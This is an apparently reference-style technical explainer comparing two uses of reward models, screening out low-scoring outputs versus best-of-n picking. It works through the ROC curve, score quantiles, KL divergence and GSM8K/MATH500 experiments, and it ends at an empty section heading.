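# Using reward models to screen out bad outputs versus to pick the best ones

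## What does it mean to screen with a reward model, and what does it mean to pick with one?

A reward model reads a prompt and one output from a language model, then returns a score that should predict how good the output is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these scores to train a language model towards outputs that score well. The scores are also useful after training, when the language model's weights are fixed. Picking with a reward model means generating several outputs for the same prompt and returning the one with the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-n, where n is the number of outputs. Screening means setting a cut-off, rejecting any output that scores below it, and then generating another or returning nothing.

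Both uses rely on scores that are partly wrong, and the question is which use those errors harm more. A screen with a very high cut-off is almost the same as best-of-n, because both return an output from the very top of the score range. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, as selection gets stricter, the two procedures approach the same accuracy under mild conditions when answers are simply right or wrong. The comparison that matters is therefore between best-of-n and a light screen, which removes the worst-scoring outputs and lets most of the others through.

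### Where the scores come from

Training usually starts from comparisons, in which an annotator sees two outputs for the same prompt and marks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The chosen output names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected output attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". Developers collect many such pairs, take an existing language model, and add a final layer that outputs a single number.

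To turn comparisons into scores they need an assumption about how scores and choices relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. If the chosen output has score r_c and the rejected output has score r_r, then

P(annotator prefers the chosen output) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_c − r_r))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that the training objective indicates which of two responses should score higher, but not whether either is good. This doesn't matter for picking, which only compares scores, but it makes a cut-off for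 screening harder to choose.

Developers can also get scores in other ways. Where answers are checkable, as in mathematics, they can train a model on single outputs labelled right or wrong, and the score is then an estimated probability of being right. Safety classifiers are trained on similar labels, harmful or harmless. Developers can also skip the training and prompt a language model to grade outputs, as Dorner and colleagues did in their experiments, using grades from 0 to 10. Researchers call these systems verifiers, classifiers or judges, but here they all count as reward models because each assigns a number to an output.

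The score differs from true quality for at least two reasons. Annotators make mistakes and disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller may prefer a response because it is longer, or reward a confident wrong answer. The reward model can also learn the wrong lesson from the labels. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with people on responses altered to emphasise one feature at a time. The mismatch in preference rates exceeded 50% for vagueness and for jargon, and was about 15% for structured formatting. Such errors systematically favour recognisable kinds of output, which will therefore tend to appear at the top of the ranking.

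### One prompt, five outputs

In a hypothetical example, a user asks a language model what 12 pens cost at three for £2. The right answer is £8. The model generates five outputs, and a reward model that overrates long explanations scores each one between 0 and 1.

| Draw | Output | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "£6." | 0.35 | wrong |
| 2 | "£8, because 12 pens are four lots of three." | 0.62 | right |
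| 3 | A long, confident solution ending in £24 | 0.91 | wrong |
| 4 | A step-by-step solution ending in £8 | 0.78 | right |
| 5 | "£8." | 0.48 | right |

Best-of-5 draws all five outputs, scores them all and returns draw 3, which is wrong.

A screen checks each output as it arrives. With a cut-off of 0.5, it rejects draw 1, which scores 0.35, and sends the user draw 2, which scores 0.62. Draw 2 is right, and the system never generates draws 3 to 5. With a cut-off of 0.3, draw 1 passes and the user reads "£6" instead. With a cut-off of 0.85, the first output to pass is draw 3, the same wrong answer that best-of-5 returned, which shows how strict screening can resemble picking. With a cut-off of 0.95, none of the five draws passes, so the system either keeps drawing until it reaches some limit or gives up and returns nothing.

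The example's scores were chosen to produce this result. If the long wrong solution had scored 0.70, best-of-5 would have correctly returned draw 4, while the screen at 0.3 would still have let "£6" through. But the difference in procedure carries over to other cases. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) distinguish ranking, which selects the best of several candidates, from verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate independently. Under best-of-n, whether an output reaches the user depends on how its score compares with the other candidates' scores, whereas under a screen it depends on the output's own score and on whether an earlier output has already passed.

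One consequence is that the scale of the scores matters for screening but not for picking. If we halve every score in the table, best-of-5 still returns draw 3, but the screen at 0.5 now rejects all five outputs. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) state in *Whether or Where?* that, in general, best-of-n depends only on the ranks of the scores, so any rescaling that keeps the order doesn't change the result.

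The other consequence is that best-of-n always returns something, even if all n outputs are poor. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, describe this as returning the "least bad" of many unacceptable options. They propose a threshold, so that a customer-service chatbot with no acceptable answer can hand the query to a person.

Best-of-n uses exactly n draws, which a developer can run at the same time. A screen that redraws uses an unpredictable number of draws, which depends on the cut-off, and Dorner and colleagues note that it is harder to run in parallel.

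The term "rejection sampling" has two meanings in this literature. Dorner and colleagues use it for drawing outputs until one passes. Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of a textbook on human feedback, uses it for scoring many outputs, keeping the top-ranked ones, and fine-tuning the language model on them. The second procedure doesn't require a fixed cut-off, and Lambert treats it as closely related to best-of-n.

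### What each use is for

People pick with a reward model to raise average quality without retraining. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported a score of 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, without extra computation at answering time. The score rose to 82% when the model made several parallel attempts at each problem. According to R&D World, a trade publication, the method discards patches that break visible tests, then uses an internal scoring model to choose the best of the rest. The gain of about five points therefore comes from screening and picking together, and the published figures do not separate their effects.

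People screen to keep rare bad outputs away from users. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and very explicit case. The system had to continue a three-sentence story excerpt with one more sentence in which no character came to physical harm. A classifier scored each proposed sentence for injury, and the system redrew until a sentence passed, with a limit of 100 attempts in the quality tests. The score predicted harm, so the screen rejected high scores, but the procedure is otherwise the one described above. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to avoid "even a single catastrophic failure" while keeping average story quality roughly the same. They contrasted this aim with most earlier work on aligning language models, which had sought good average performance in settings where no single mistake is a disaster.

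Screens of this general kind now run in commercial products. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports refusal rates from the first week after classifiers went live on production traffic, and refusals are the downside of such a screen for users.

Screening and picking are not perfectly separate. Rho and Lee also tune their threshold for speed, stopping at the first acceptable output instead of generating a full batch. Still, the two aims explain why the same reward model can satisfy one developer and fail another. A developer who picks needs the highest-scoring output to be good, while one with a light screen needs bad outputs to score low.

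### The two errors of a screen, and the ROC curve

A screen can mistakenly let a bad output through (a false acceptance) or discard a good one (a false rejection). Moving the cut-off makes one error less common and the other more common. Suppose a language model produces 1,000 outputs to one prompt, 800 good and 200 bad, and we compare three cut-offs (the counts are again invented).

| Cut-off | Good, accepted | Good, rejected (false rejections) | Bad, accepted (false acceptances) | Bad, rejected | Good share of accepted outputs |
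|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 760 | 40 | 120 | 80 | 86% |
| Middle | 640 | 160 | 40 | 160 | 94% |
| High | 240 | 560 | 8 | 192 | 97% |

The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots the share of bad outputs accepted, on the horizontal axis, against the share of good outputs accepted, on the vertical axis, for every cut-off. The low cut-off in the table gives the point (0.60, 0.95), the middle one (0.20, 0.80) and the high one (0.04, 0.30). Light screens sit near the top right corner, where nearly everything passes, and strict ones near the bottom left. A score that carried no information would trace the diagonal, since any cut-off would accept the same share of good outputs as of bad ones. A perfect score would go straight up the left edge and then along the top.

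The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly drawn good output scores higher than a randomly drawn bad one. It measures how well a reward model ranks outputs on average, across the whole range of scores. Two reward models can therefore have the same area even if their curves differ considerably near the corners, where the score threshold is very high or very low.

False rejections and false acceptances rarely do equal harm. If the system can redraw, a false rejection mostly just wastes computation. In the table, the high cut-off rejects 70% of the good outputs and needs about four draws per answer, compared with 1.1 at the low cut-off. A false acceptance ends the search and gives the user a bad output. Stroebl and colleagues make this point about unit tests used to check code. Redrawing will eventually produce a correct solution that passes, unless the tests reject every correct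 solution, but it doesn't lower the chance that a passing solution is wrong. If the system can't redraw, false rejections also affect the user, who gets a refusal even though a good answer existed.

Papers name these errors in opposite ways, which can be seriously misleading. Dorner and colleagues, Stroebl and colleagues, and Rho and Lee all treat "good" as the positive class, so their "false positive" is a bad output that passes. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026), which analyses a safety screen followed by a pick, also uses "false positives" for unsafe outputs that get through. Ziegler and colleagues built a detector of injuries, so for them "positive" means harmful, and a harmful sentence that passes is a "false negative". They report a false positive rate of around 25%, which means the screen discarded about a quarter of the harmless sentences, a tolerable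 loss. In Dorner and colleagues' usage, the same figure would mean that about a quarter of the bad outputs reached the reader.

### Score quantiles and the two tails

Raw scores are hard to compare across prompts or reward models because their scale is largely arbitrary. Ranks are easier to compare. An output's score quantile, written u, is the share of outputs to the same prompt that score lower. If the step-by-step solution to the pens question outscores 90% of everything the language model might have written in reply, its quantile is 0.9. As long as ties are negligible, quantiles spread evenly from 0 to 1 however tightly the scores bunch together, so a tenth of all outputs lie above u = 0.9. This is a standard result, and *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) proves it for language-model outputs.

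We can plot average true quality against u, with u on the horizontal axis. Gui and colleagues call the height of this curve Q(u). For a useful reward model the curve rises from left to right, but seldom evenly. It may be steep on the left, where the score separates nonsense from competent work, and nearly flat on the right, where higher scores no longer distinguish excellent outputs from good ones. It may even fall at the far right, if the highest scores go to outputs that exploit a flaw in the reward model, such as its bias towards length. The small fractions of outputs at the left and right edges are called the lower and upper tails. A light screen removes a strip on the left and returns an output from anywhere in the remainder. When n is large, best-of-n returns an output from close to the right edge.

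A reward model's error can therefore ruin one use and barely affect the other. Suppose one output in 200 is worthless but gets a top score, and the other scores are sound. A light screen that rejects the bottom fifth will return such an output about 0.6% of the time. Best-of-200 will return one about 63% of the time, the chance that at least one appears in 200 draws. Now suppose one output in 200 is harmful and gets a middling score. Best-of-200 will almost never return it, because another output will nearly always score higher. The light screen will return it about 0.6% of the time, slightly more often than with no screen.

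## Which part of the score range does each use depend on?

Best-of-n and screening both return outputs whose expected quality is a weighted average of the quality curve Q(u), but with different weights. A screen gives equal weight to every score quantile that passes, while best-of-n concentrates its weight on the quantiles nearest 1, and more so as n grows. This assumes that the system draws outputs independently, that ties between scores are negligible, and that the screen redraws until an output passes.

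### The two sets of weights

A single random output has a quantile below t with probability t, because quantiles spread evenly from 0 to 1. The winner of best-of-n has a quantile below t only if all n outputs do, which happens with probability t^n. Differentiating t^n gives the density of the winner's quantile, n·t^(n−1). If V(n) is the expected true quality of the winner, then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

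Gui and colleagues prove this identity using a framework they credit to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025). That paper replaces raw scores with evenly spread quantiles, which turns a question about an enormous space of possible texts into one about a curve on the interval from 0 to 1.

The formula for a screen takes one step and is this reference's own calculation. If the screen rejects the bottom fraction a of outputs, the survivors' quantiles spread evenly from a to 1, and their expected quality is

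S(a) = 1/(1−a) · ∫ₐ¹ Q(u) du

To audit the top of a reward model's range, Gui and colleagues subtract the overall mean from the same average and call the result the "tail excess". The tail excess is also the exact gain from a screen with that cut-off, where a is the fraction rejected for one prompt. A fixed cut-off on the raw score may reject very different fractions for different prompts.

The winner of best-of-16 has an average quantile of 16/17, or about 0.94, and falls in the lower half of the range once in 65,536 attempts. With n = 64, the winner scores above the 99th percentile 47% of the time. When a screen rejects the worst tenth, 1.1% of the remaining outputs score above that percentile, compared with 1% when there is no selection.

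*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) measures how much of the original distribution a selection rule still uses, which it calls relative effective sample size. For best-of-n, this equals (2n−1)/n², which is 75% for n = 2, 23% for n = 8 and 12% for n = 16. For the light screen, it is 90%.

Developers can estimate V(n) from a modest pool of labelled outputs. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a method that scores the pool once, then averages over every subset of size n, using only each output's rank. In the tiny pool of five answers to the pens question, the answers from lowest score to highest are wrong, right, right, right and wrong. One answer picked at random is right 60% of the time. Best-of-2 is also right 60% of the time, best-of-3 40%, best-of-4 20%, and best-of-5 never. A screen that removes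 only the lowest-scoring answer leaves three right answers out of four.

### What one more sample adds

A developer who already draws n samples may want to know whether another is worth having. Gui and colleagues derive the answer from the same curve:

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1−u) dQ(u)

Here dQ(u) is the change in quality as the curve passes u. An extra sample matters only if it outscores the current best. The result then moves to a higher quantile, and quality changes by the difference in Q between the two quantiles. A rise or fall at u counts only if all n earlier samples lie below u, which has probability uⁿ, and the new one lies above it, which has probability 1−u. The product is largest at u = n/(n+1), so the second sample's effect on quality depends most on how Q changes around the median, and the 65th sample's on how it changes around the 98th percentile.

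Suppose a reward model is useful in the middle of its score range and badly wrong at the top. Average quality is 0.4 for outputs in the lower half of scores, 0.8 from the median to the 99th percentile, and 0.2 in the top 1%. When we pick the highest-scoring output, each extra sample raises expected quality by making the pick more likely to score above the median, and lowers it by making the pick more likely to land in the top 1%. The second sample gains 0.100 and loses 0.006. The sixth gains 0.0063 and loses 0.0057, and the seventh loses more than it gains. The gain halves with each sample because the best output so far is increasingly likely to be above the median already, while the loss shrinks by only 1%.

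Expected quality in this example rises from 0.594 with no selection to 0.759 at n = 6, then falls to 0.711 at n = 16 and 0.515 at n = 64, which is worse than not selecting. As n grows without limit, it approaches 0.2, the height of the curve at its right edge. A screen that rejects the lowest-scoring tenth gets 0.616. The defect hardly affects this screen, but the gain over no selection is only 0.022, much less than best-of-6 provides. Rejecting the whole lower half would give 0.788, better than best-of-n at any n.

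Gui and colleagues prove that V(n), the average quality with n samples, has no more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, extra samples never lower average quality. If Q rises and then falls, V(n) has a single peak or falls from the start, so a developer can safely stop adding samples as soon as one fails to raise V(n).

Khalaf and colleagues make a stronger claim, that for any bounded, non-negative true reward, quality under best-of-n either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once, but this is too strong. Suppose Q jumps from 0.4 to 0.8 at u = 0.5, drops back to 0.4 at 0.9, and returns to 0.8 at 0.9999. By the formula above, the second sample raises expected quality, the sixth lowers it and the 101st raises it again. Their claim holds when Q changes direction at most once, which may well be the usual case, but a developer would need to check the curve before relying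 on it.

### How far selection can multiply a bad output's chances

The quality curve shows averages, so for rare and serious failures it also helps to know the worst result selection could produce if the reward model made the most damaging errors possible.

Let p be the probability that the language model produces a dangerous output. Best-of-n can return a dangerous output only if at least one of the n draws is dangerous, which has probability 1 − (1−p)ⁿ. This is at most np, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of any kind of output by at most n. At worst, a screen that rejects a fraction a of all outputs accepts every dangerous one. The probability that an accepted output is dangerous is then p/(1−a), so screening multiplies the probability by at most 1/(1−a).

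These bounds hold for any reward model, even one that gives its highest scores to the worst outputs. If one output in 100,000 is dangerous, best-of-16 returns a dangerous one at most 16 times in 100,000. If a screen rejects the lowest-scoring tenth of outputs, at most 1.11 in 100,000 of those that pass are dangerous.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the same two factors to connect average ranking errors to selection. Besides best-of-n, they study a quantilizer that draws at random from the top 1/M of scores. This is a screen with a = 1 − 1/M, and its factor is at most M no matter how many samples the system draws.

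They suppose that the reward model misorders a fraction ε of random pairs of outputs. Selection multiplies the probability of each output by at most the factor just derived. The reward model therefore misorders a selected output and a random one at most nε of the time under best-of-n, and at most ε/(1−a) of the time under a screen.

What this guarantees depends on how much each use gains when the scores are right. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out how often each use beats a single random output when the score decides the winner. For best-of-n, the win rate is n/(n+1) if ties are negligible, because n of the n+1 random draws belong to best-of-n and each draw is equally likely to score highest. For a screen, it is 1 − (1−a)/2. Best-of-16 therefore wins 94% of the time and the light screen 55%.

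Combining the two papers' results gives a rough comparison. If the reward model misorders 2% of pairs, best-of-16 is guaranteed to win on true quality at least 62% of the time, and the light screen at least 53%. If it misorders 5%, the guarantees fall to 14% and 49%. The two guarantees are equal at about 2.6%. Learned reward models often misorder far more pairs than that, which makes the guarantee for best-of-16 nearly worthless. Best-of-16 may still perform well with such a model, because the bound assumes that the errors fall where they do the most harm, and errors spread through the middle of the score range would have very little effect on best-of-16.

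### How far each use moves the distribution

Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by KL divergence. Selection multiplies each output's probability by some factor, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the outputs that selection returns. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

A screen multiplies the probability of every surviving output by the same factor, 1/(1−a), so the divergence is −log(1−a). OpenAI's post gives this formula in words for any rule that redraws until a sample falls in a chosen set. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) derives it as minus the logarithm of the acceptance rate, and Beirami and colleagues also prove it for a screen that redraws until the score reaches a threshold.

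For best-of-n, the factor is n·u^(n−1), which varies with the quantile u. Its logarithm is log n + (n−1)·log u. The average of log u over the winners is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

Best-of-16 moves the distribution by 1.84 nats. Rejecting the worst tenth of outputs moves it by 0.105 nats, which is less than best-of-2 does. A screen would have to reject about 84% of outputs to move it by 1.84 nats.

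| Selection | Largest factor for any output | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that the returned output is in the top 1% of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, worst 10% rejected | 1.11 | 0.105 | 1.1% |
| Best-of-2 | 2 | 0.193 | 2.0% |
| Screen, worst 84% rejected | 6.25 | 1.83 | 6.25% |
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 1.84 | 14.9% |
| Best-of-64 | 64 | 3.17 | 47.4% |

The strict screen and best-of-16 have almost the same KL divergence, yet best-of-16 returns an output from the top 1% more than twice as often. KL divergence measures how far the distribution has moved, but not which outputs became more likely. Choi and colleagues similarly note that, in their setting, selection rules with equal KL divergence can produce different gains in quality.

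Beirami and colleagues find that best-of-n wins more often than a screen that redraws rejected outputs, when both have the same divergence. By their formulas, best-of-16 wins 94% of comparisons and the matching screen wins 92%. But a win here means a higher reward-model score, so these rates don't account for errors in the score. If the errors lie in the top 1% of the range, the extra weight that best-of-16 places there could easily cancel its two-point lead.

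### Is the best-of-n formula exact?

Beirami and colleagues prove that log n − (n−1)/n, which many papers have treated as the exact divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. For example, if a language model has two equally likely outputs and the reward model prefers one, best-of-n returns the preferred output nearly every time once n is moderately large. That output's probability can at most double, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

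The disagreement is mostly about repeated outputs. OpenAI's post gave the formula for distributions in which no single output has a positive probability. Language models have finite vocabularies and can repeat an output, so they don't meet this condition, but the resulting error is often negligible. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is off by at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. For a long answer with δ of one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats at n = 16. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", where a few short answers have most of the probability, the formula considerably overstates the divergence.

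*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the formula is exact if every output has its own score and the scores are continuous, and that it is an upper bound under weaker conditions that allow different outputs to share a score. If anything, then, published plots that use the formula overstate how far best-of-n has moved the model, which is why Beirami and colleagues call such plots conservative.

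Tied scores affect more than the divergence. Suppose a judge gives whole-number grades and awards the top grade to 30% of outputs. Choi and colleagues derive the factor for this situation, assuming that best-of-n breaks ties at random. For a group of tied outputs it is

(Fⁿ − F₋ⁿ) / (F − F₋)

where F is the share of outputs that score at or below that grade and F₋ the share that score strictly below it. For the top grade, F is 1 and F₋ is 0.7, so best-of-16 multiplies each top-graded output's chance by 3.3, not by 16. As n grows the factor approaches 1/0.3, and the divergence can never exceed log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats. Best-of-n has then turned into a screen that accepts only the top grade. A coarse score limits how hard picking can press on errors at the top, though it also prevents picking from telling the best outputs apart.

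### When a small defect becomes visible

Suppose a reward model is sound except in the top fraction d of its scores, where true quality may be anything. Gui and colleagues bound the resulting change in expected quality under best-of-n. As a share of the whole range from worst to best, it is at most

1 − (1−d)ⁿ, which is never more than nd

This is the chance that the winner comes from the defective region. The bound is exact when quality there drops from the best possible to the worst possible. The corresponding bound for a screen is d/(1−a) if the screen doesn't reject any of the defective region, which is also this reference's own calculation.

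With a defect in the top 1%, best-of-16 can lose up to 14.9% of the range and best-of-64 up to 47.4%, while the light screen can lose at most 1.1%. A defect in the top 0.01% has almost no effect on any of the three. Best-of-16 can lose at most 0.16% of the range to it, and the defect becomes dominant only when n is around 10,000.

A developer therefore can't show that best-of-n is safe at large n by testing it at small n. Gui and colleagues prove that for any curve of quality against n measured up to some n, there is another that matches it as closely as desired over that range and then returns to the average quality of an unselected output. Whether real scores behave this way depends on how scoring errors are distributed. A screen with a fixed cut-off doesn't have this problem, because further redraws don't push the accepted outputs towards higher scores.

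### One reward model's misses in three places

This example is also this reference's own calculation, with invented figures. Of all outputs to a prompt, 5% are bad. Most of these score in the bottom tenth, where they make up 4% of all outputs, and the other 1% score higher. A developer either screens out the bottom tenth or uses best-of-n.

After screening removes the lowest-scoring 10% of outputs, the bad outputs left are 1% of the original total, or 1.1% of the outputs that remain. Where they score within the upper nine tenths doesn't affect this share, but it is decisive for best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring output.

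| Where the missed bad outputs lie | Bad outputs after screening | Best-of-16 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly above the cut-off | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| In a strip just above the cut-off | 1.1% | almost none | almost none |
| Filling the top 1% of scores | 1.1% | 14.9% | 47.4% |

With an even spread, every part of the range above the cut-off contains the same proportion of bad outputs, so a higher score within that range doesn't make an output less likely to be bad. Best-of-2 returns a bad output 1.5% of the time, and best-of-4 matches the screen's 1.1%. Going from 4 draws to 16 barely lowers that rate, though the extra draws might still produce better outputs among the good ones.

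If the misses sit between the 10th and 11th percentiles, best-of-16 would return a miss only if all 16 draws landed at or below the 11th percentile, which has a probability of less than one in a quadrillion. Picking is far safer than the light screen in this case, so a developer who chose the screen for its robustness would have chosen wrongly.

When the misses fill the top 1% of scores, best-of-16 triples the rate of bad outputs from its original 5%. Best-of-2 lowers the rate to 2.4%, because it discards most of the bad outputs at the bottom and seldom draws one from the top. From n = 6 onwards, best-of-n does worse than a single random output.

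The example favors the screen by assuming that four fifths of the bad outputs score in the bottom tenth. If they all scored around the middle instead, the screen would raise the bad share from 5% to 5.6%, while best-of-16 would remove nearly all the bad outputs.

The light screen multiplies each surviving output's chance of reaching the user by 1.11, and best-of-16 multiplies it by 16u¹⁵, so the two are equal at u = 0.84. A missed bad output is more likely to reach the user through the screen if it scores below the 84th percentile, and through best-of-16 if it scores above. With best-of-64, the crossover rises to the 94th percentile. Picking then does more harm over a narrower range of scores, but within that range it can multiply a bad output's chance of reaching the user by as much as 64.

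## With the same reward model and the same compute, which gives better outputs?

Screening gives outputs at least as good as those from best-of-n for the same average number of draws, as long as higher-scoring outputs are never worse on average. Dorner and colleagues prove this in an ICLR 2026 paper for answers that are either right or wrong. The advantage of screening is largest when compute is limited and disappears as compute grows. It also depends on drawing outputs one at a time, which can keep users waiting.

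### Accuracy and cost from one point on the ROC curve

Suppose 90% of a language model's outputs to a prompt are good, and a light screen accepts 98% of the good outputs and 40% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, it accepts 882 good and 40 bad, so the share of bad outputs falls from 10% to 4.3% (40 of 922). Since 92.2% of outputs pass, the system generates an average of 1/0.922, or about 1.08, outputs per answer.

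The same steps work for any cut-off. Let π be the share of good outputs before selection, T the share of good outputs that the screen accepts, and F the share of bad outputs that it accepts. Then

average draws = 1 / (πT + (1−π)F)

accuracy = πT / (πT + (1−π)F)

Every cut-off is a point (F, T) on the ROC curve, so the curve and π together fix the screen's accuracy at every budget. Dorner and colleagues show that the same two ingredients also fix the accuracy of best-of-n:

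accuracy of best-of-n = 1 − (1−π) · n · ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(n−1) dF

Here ψ(F) is the share of all outputs, good and bad, that a screen at that point on the curve would reject. Best-of-n fails when a bad output outscores the other n−1. Any of the n draws could be that output, each draw is bad with probability 1−π, and each of the other outputs scores lower with probability ψ(F). The integral averages over the bad output's possible scores.

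With n = 2, the formula reduces to π² + 2π(1−π) · AUC, where AUC is the area under the ROC curve. The selected output is good if both draws are good, or if only one is good and the reward model ranks it above the bad one. Best-of-2 therefore depends on the reward model's average ranking ability across the whole score range, while a screen depends on a single point on the ROC curve.

Best-of-n draws a whole number of outputs per prompt, so to match the light screen's average of 1.08 draws, a developer could use best-of-2 on about 8% of prompts, chosen at random, and take a single output for the rest. Even with a reward model that ranked perfectly, this would lower the share of bad outputs only to 9.2%, compared with 4.3% for the screen. Best-of-2 draws a second output even when the first is good, as it is nine times in ten. The screen redraws only after a rejection, and 60 of the 78 outputs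 it rejects per thousand are bad.

Dorner and colleagues express this difference as a rate. Starting from one draw, screening can increase accuracy at a rate of up to π per extra draw, while best-of-n gains at most π(1−π) from a second draw. In the example, these limits are 0.9 and 0.09.

### Why the screen wins at equal average compute

Strict screens have the advantage too. Suppose a screen accepts only outputs with scores in the top 1/n, so that it needs n draws on average, the same number as best-of-n. Its chance of returning an output from the top fraction x of scores is nx, or 1 if nx is greater than 1. The chance for best-of-n is 1 − (1−x)ⁿ, as before, which is never higher than the screen's.

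With n = 16, for example, the screen returns an output from the top 5% of scores 80% of the time, compared with 56% for best-of-16. The average score quantile is 0.969 for the screen and 0.941 for best-of-16. Best-of-16 sometimes draws three or four excellent candidates but uses only one, and sometimes it draws none. The screen stops at the first excellent candidate, which leaves more draws for prompts where the first attempts were poor.

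A higher score is only an advantage if quality doesn't fall as scores rise. For right-or-wrong answers, Dorner and colleagues state this condition as a concave ROC curve, one that never gets steeper from left to right. The curve's slope at a given cut-off is the chance that a good output gets that score divided by the chance that a bad output does. If that ratio never falls as scores rise, the share of good outputs at each score never falls either. Under the same condition, adding draws to best-of-n never lowers its accuracy, so overoptimization of right-or-wrong answers can only happen if the curve isn't concave.

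If the condition fails at the very top, the result can reverse, and a strict screen can return bad outputs more often than best-of-n at equal compute. For example, if the top 1% of scores all belong to bad outputs, a screen that takes 16 draws on average returns one of those outputs 16% of the time, compared with 14.9% for best-of-16. At 64 draws, the figures are 64% and 47%.

### The two corners of the curve

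A light screen operates at the top right of the ROC curve, so its results depend on how rarely good outputs get the lowest scores. A strict screen operates at the bottom left, where results depend on how rarely bad outputs get the highest scores. Best-of-n depends on the whole curve when n is small and increasingly on the bottom left corner as n grows.

The slope of the curve at the origin determines the accuracy that strict screens and best-of-n both approach, as Dorner and colleagues prove. If the curve starts from the origin with slope k, the limit is

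kπ / (kπ + 1 − π)

Selection can multiply the odds that an output is good by at most k, where a good output is k times as likely as a bad one to get the very highest scores. If some good outputs score above every bad one, the curve starts above the origin and the probability of selecting a good output can approach 100%.

Two reward models can be equally good at screening out bad outputs but differ in how well they pick the best ones. Suppose 10% of outputs are bad before selection. Hypothetical Model A gives only two grades, pass and fail, and passes 98% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones, as in the example above. Hypothetical Model B fails the same outputs, but gives a top grade to 60% of the good outputs and 2% of the bad ones.

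| Selection | Average draws | Bad outputs with model A | Bad outputs with model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Screen that rejects fails | 1.08 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Screen that accepts only B's top grade | 1.85 | n/a | 0.37% |
| Best-of-2 | 2 | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 4.3% | 0.80% |
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 4.3% | 0.37% |

A developer who only rejects outputs that fail could use either model. One who can make more draws should clearly prefer B, which leaves less than a tenth as many bad outputs as A. The slope at the origin is 2.45 for A and 30 for B, so the odds of a good output rise from 9:1 to about 22:1 with A and 270:1 with B. With either model, screening reaches this limit with far fewer draws than best-of-n.

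Dorner and colleagues warn more generally against using accuracy at small budgets to forecast accuracy at larger ones. However well a developer has measured a screen's accuracy up to some budget, some reward models would match those measurements exactly and then fall towards 0% accuracy as the budget grows, while others would match them and rise towards 100%. For best-of-n, the match is approximate but can be made arbitrarily close. This result is starker than a similar one from Gui and colleagues. If the curve is concave, accuracy can't collapse, but it might still stall at its current level or climb to 100%. Dorner and colleagues suggest training different reward models for different budgets, which would make sense if the errors that matter at each budget lie in different parts of the curve.

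### Experiments on GSM8K and MATH500

The experiments used questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MATH500, a harder set of 500 problems. Open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Llama families wrote and graded the answers. In most runs, each grading model scored an answer five times and Dorner and colleagues averaged the scores, which gave a finer scale than whole numbers.

For a handful of GSM8K questions, they drew 1,000 answers each, estimated the ROC curve from the scores, and used the formulas to predict the accuracy of both methods. The predictions closely matched simulated selection. On one question answered by Qwen3-1.7B, best-of-n accuracy was almost the same across different grading models up to n = 3 and then diverged. On another, answered by Llama-3.2-3B, the screen beat best-of-n when both methods drew the same number of answers on average. This held for both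 grading models they tried, even though one of the ROC curves wasn't fully concave.

They then ran both methods on the full test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B answering and Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B grading. For the same average number of draws, the screen was more accurate on both sets, but best-of-n caught up at higher compute. The screen had this lead even though Dorner and colleagues counted it as wrong whenever it gave up after 25 draws. On GSM8K, the two grading models did equally well at low compute but differed at higher compute.

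The full-set results also go beyond the proof, which covers one prompt at a time. A single cut-off for a whole test set gives some questions more draws than others, with no guarantee that this allocation is a good one. The experiments suggest that it works well enough in mathematics, where graders can check each step, but they don't cover open-ended writing or harmful outputs.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tests a related prediction more widely, pairing 12 models as solvers with the same 12 as verifiers. Each solver redrew until the verifier called a solution correct, and the last attempt was kept if the verifier rejected all ten. A single round of checking was enough to estimate each pair's gain. The estimate tracked the real gains better with a limit of ten attempts than with three, as expected, because it assumes that the solver can keep redrawing until a solution passes.

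### Drawing a fixed number and choosing afterwards

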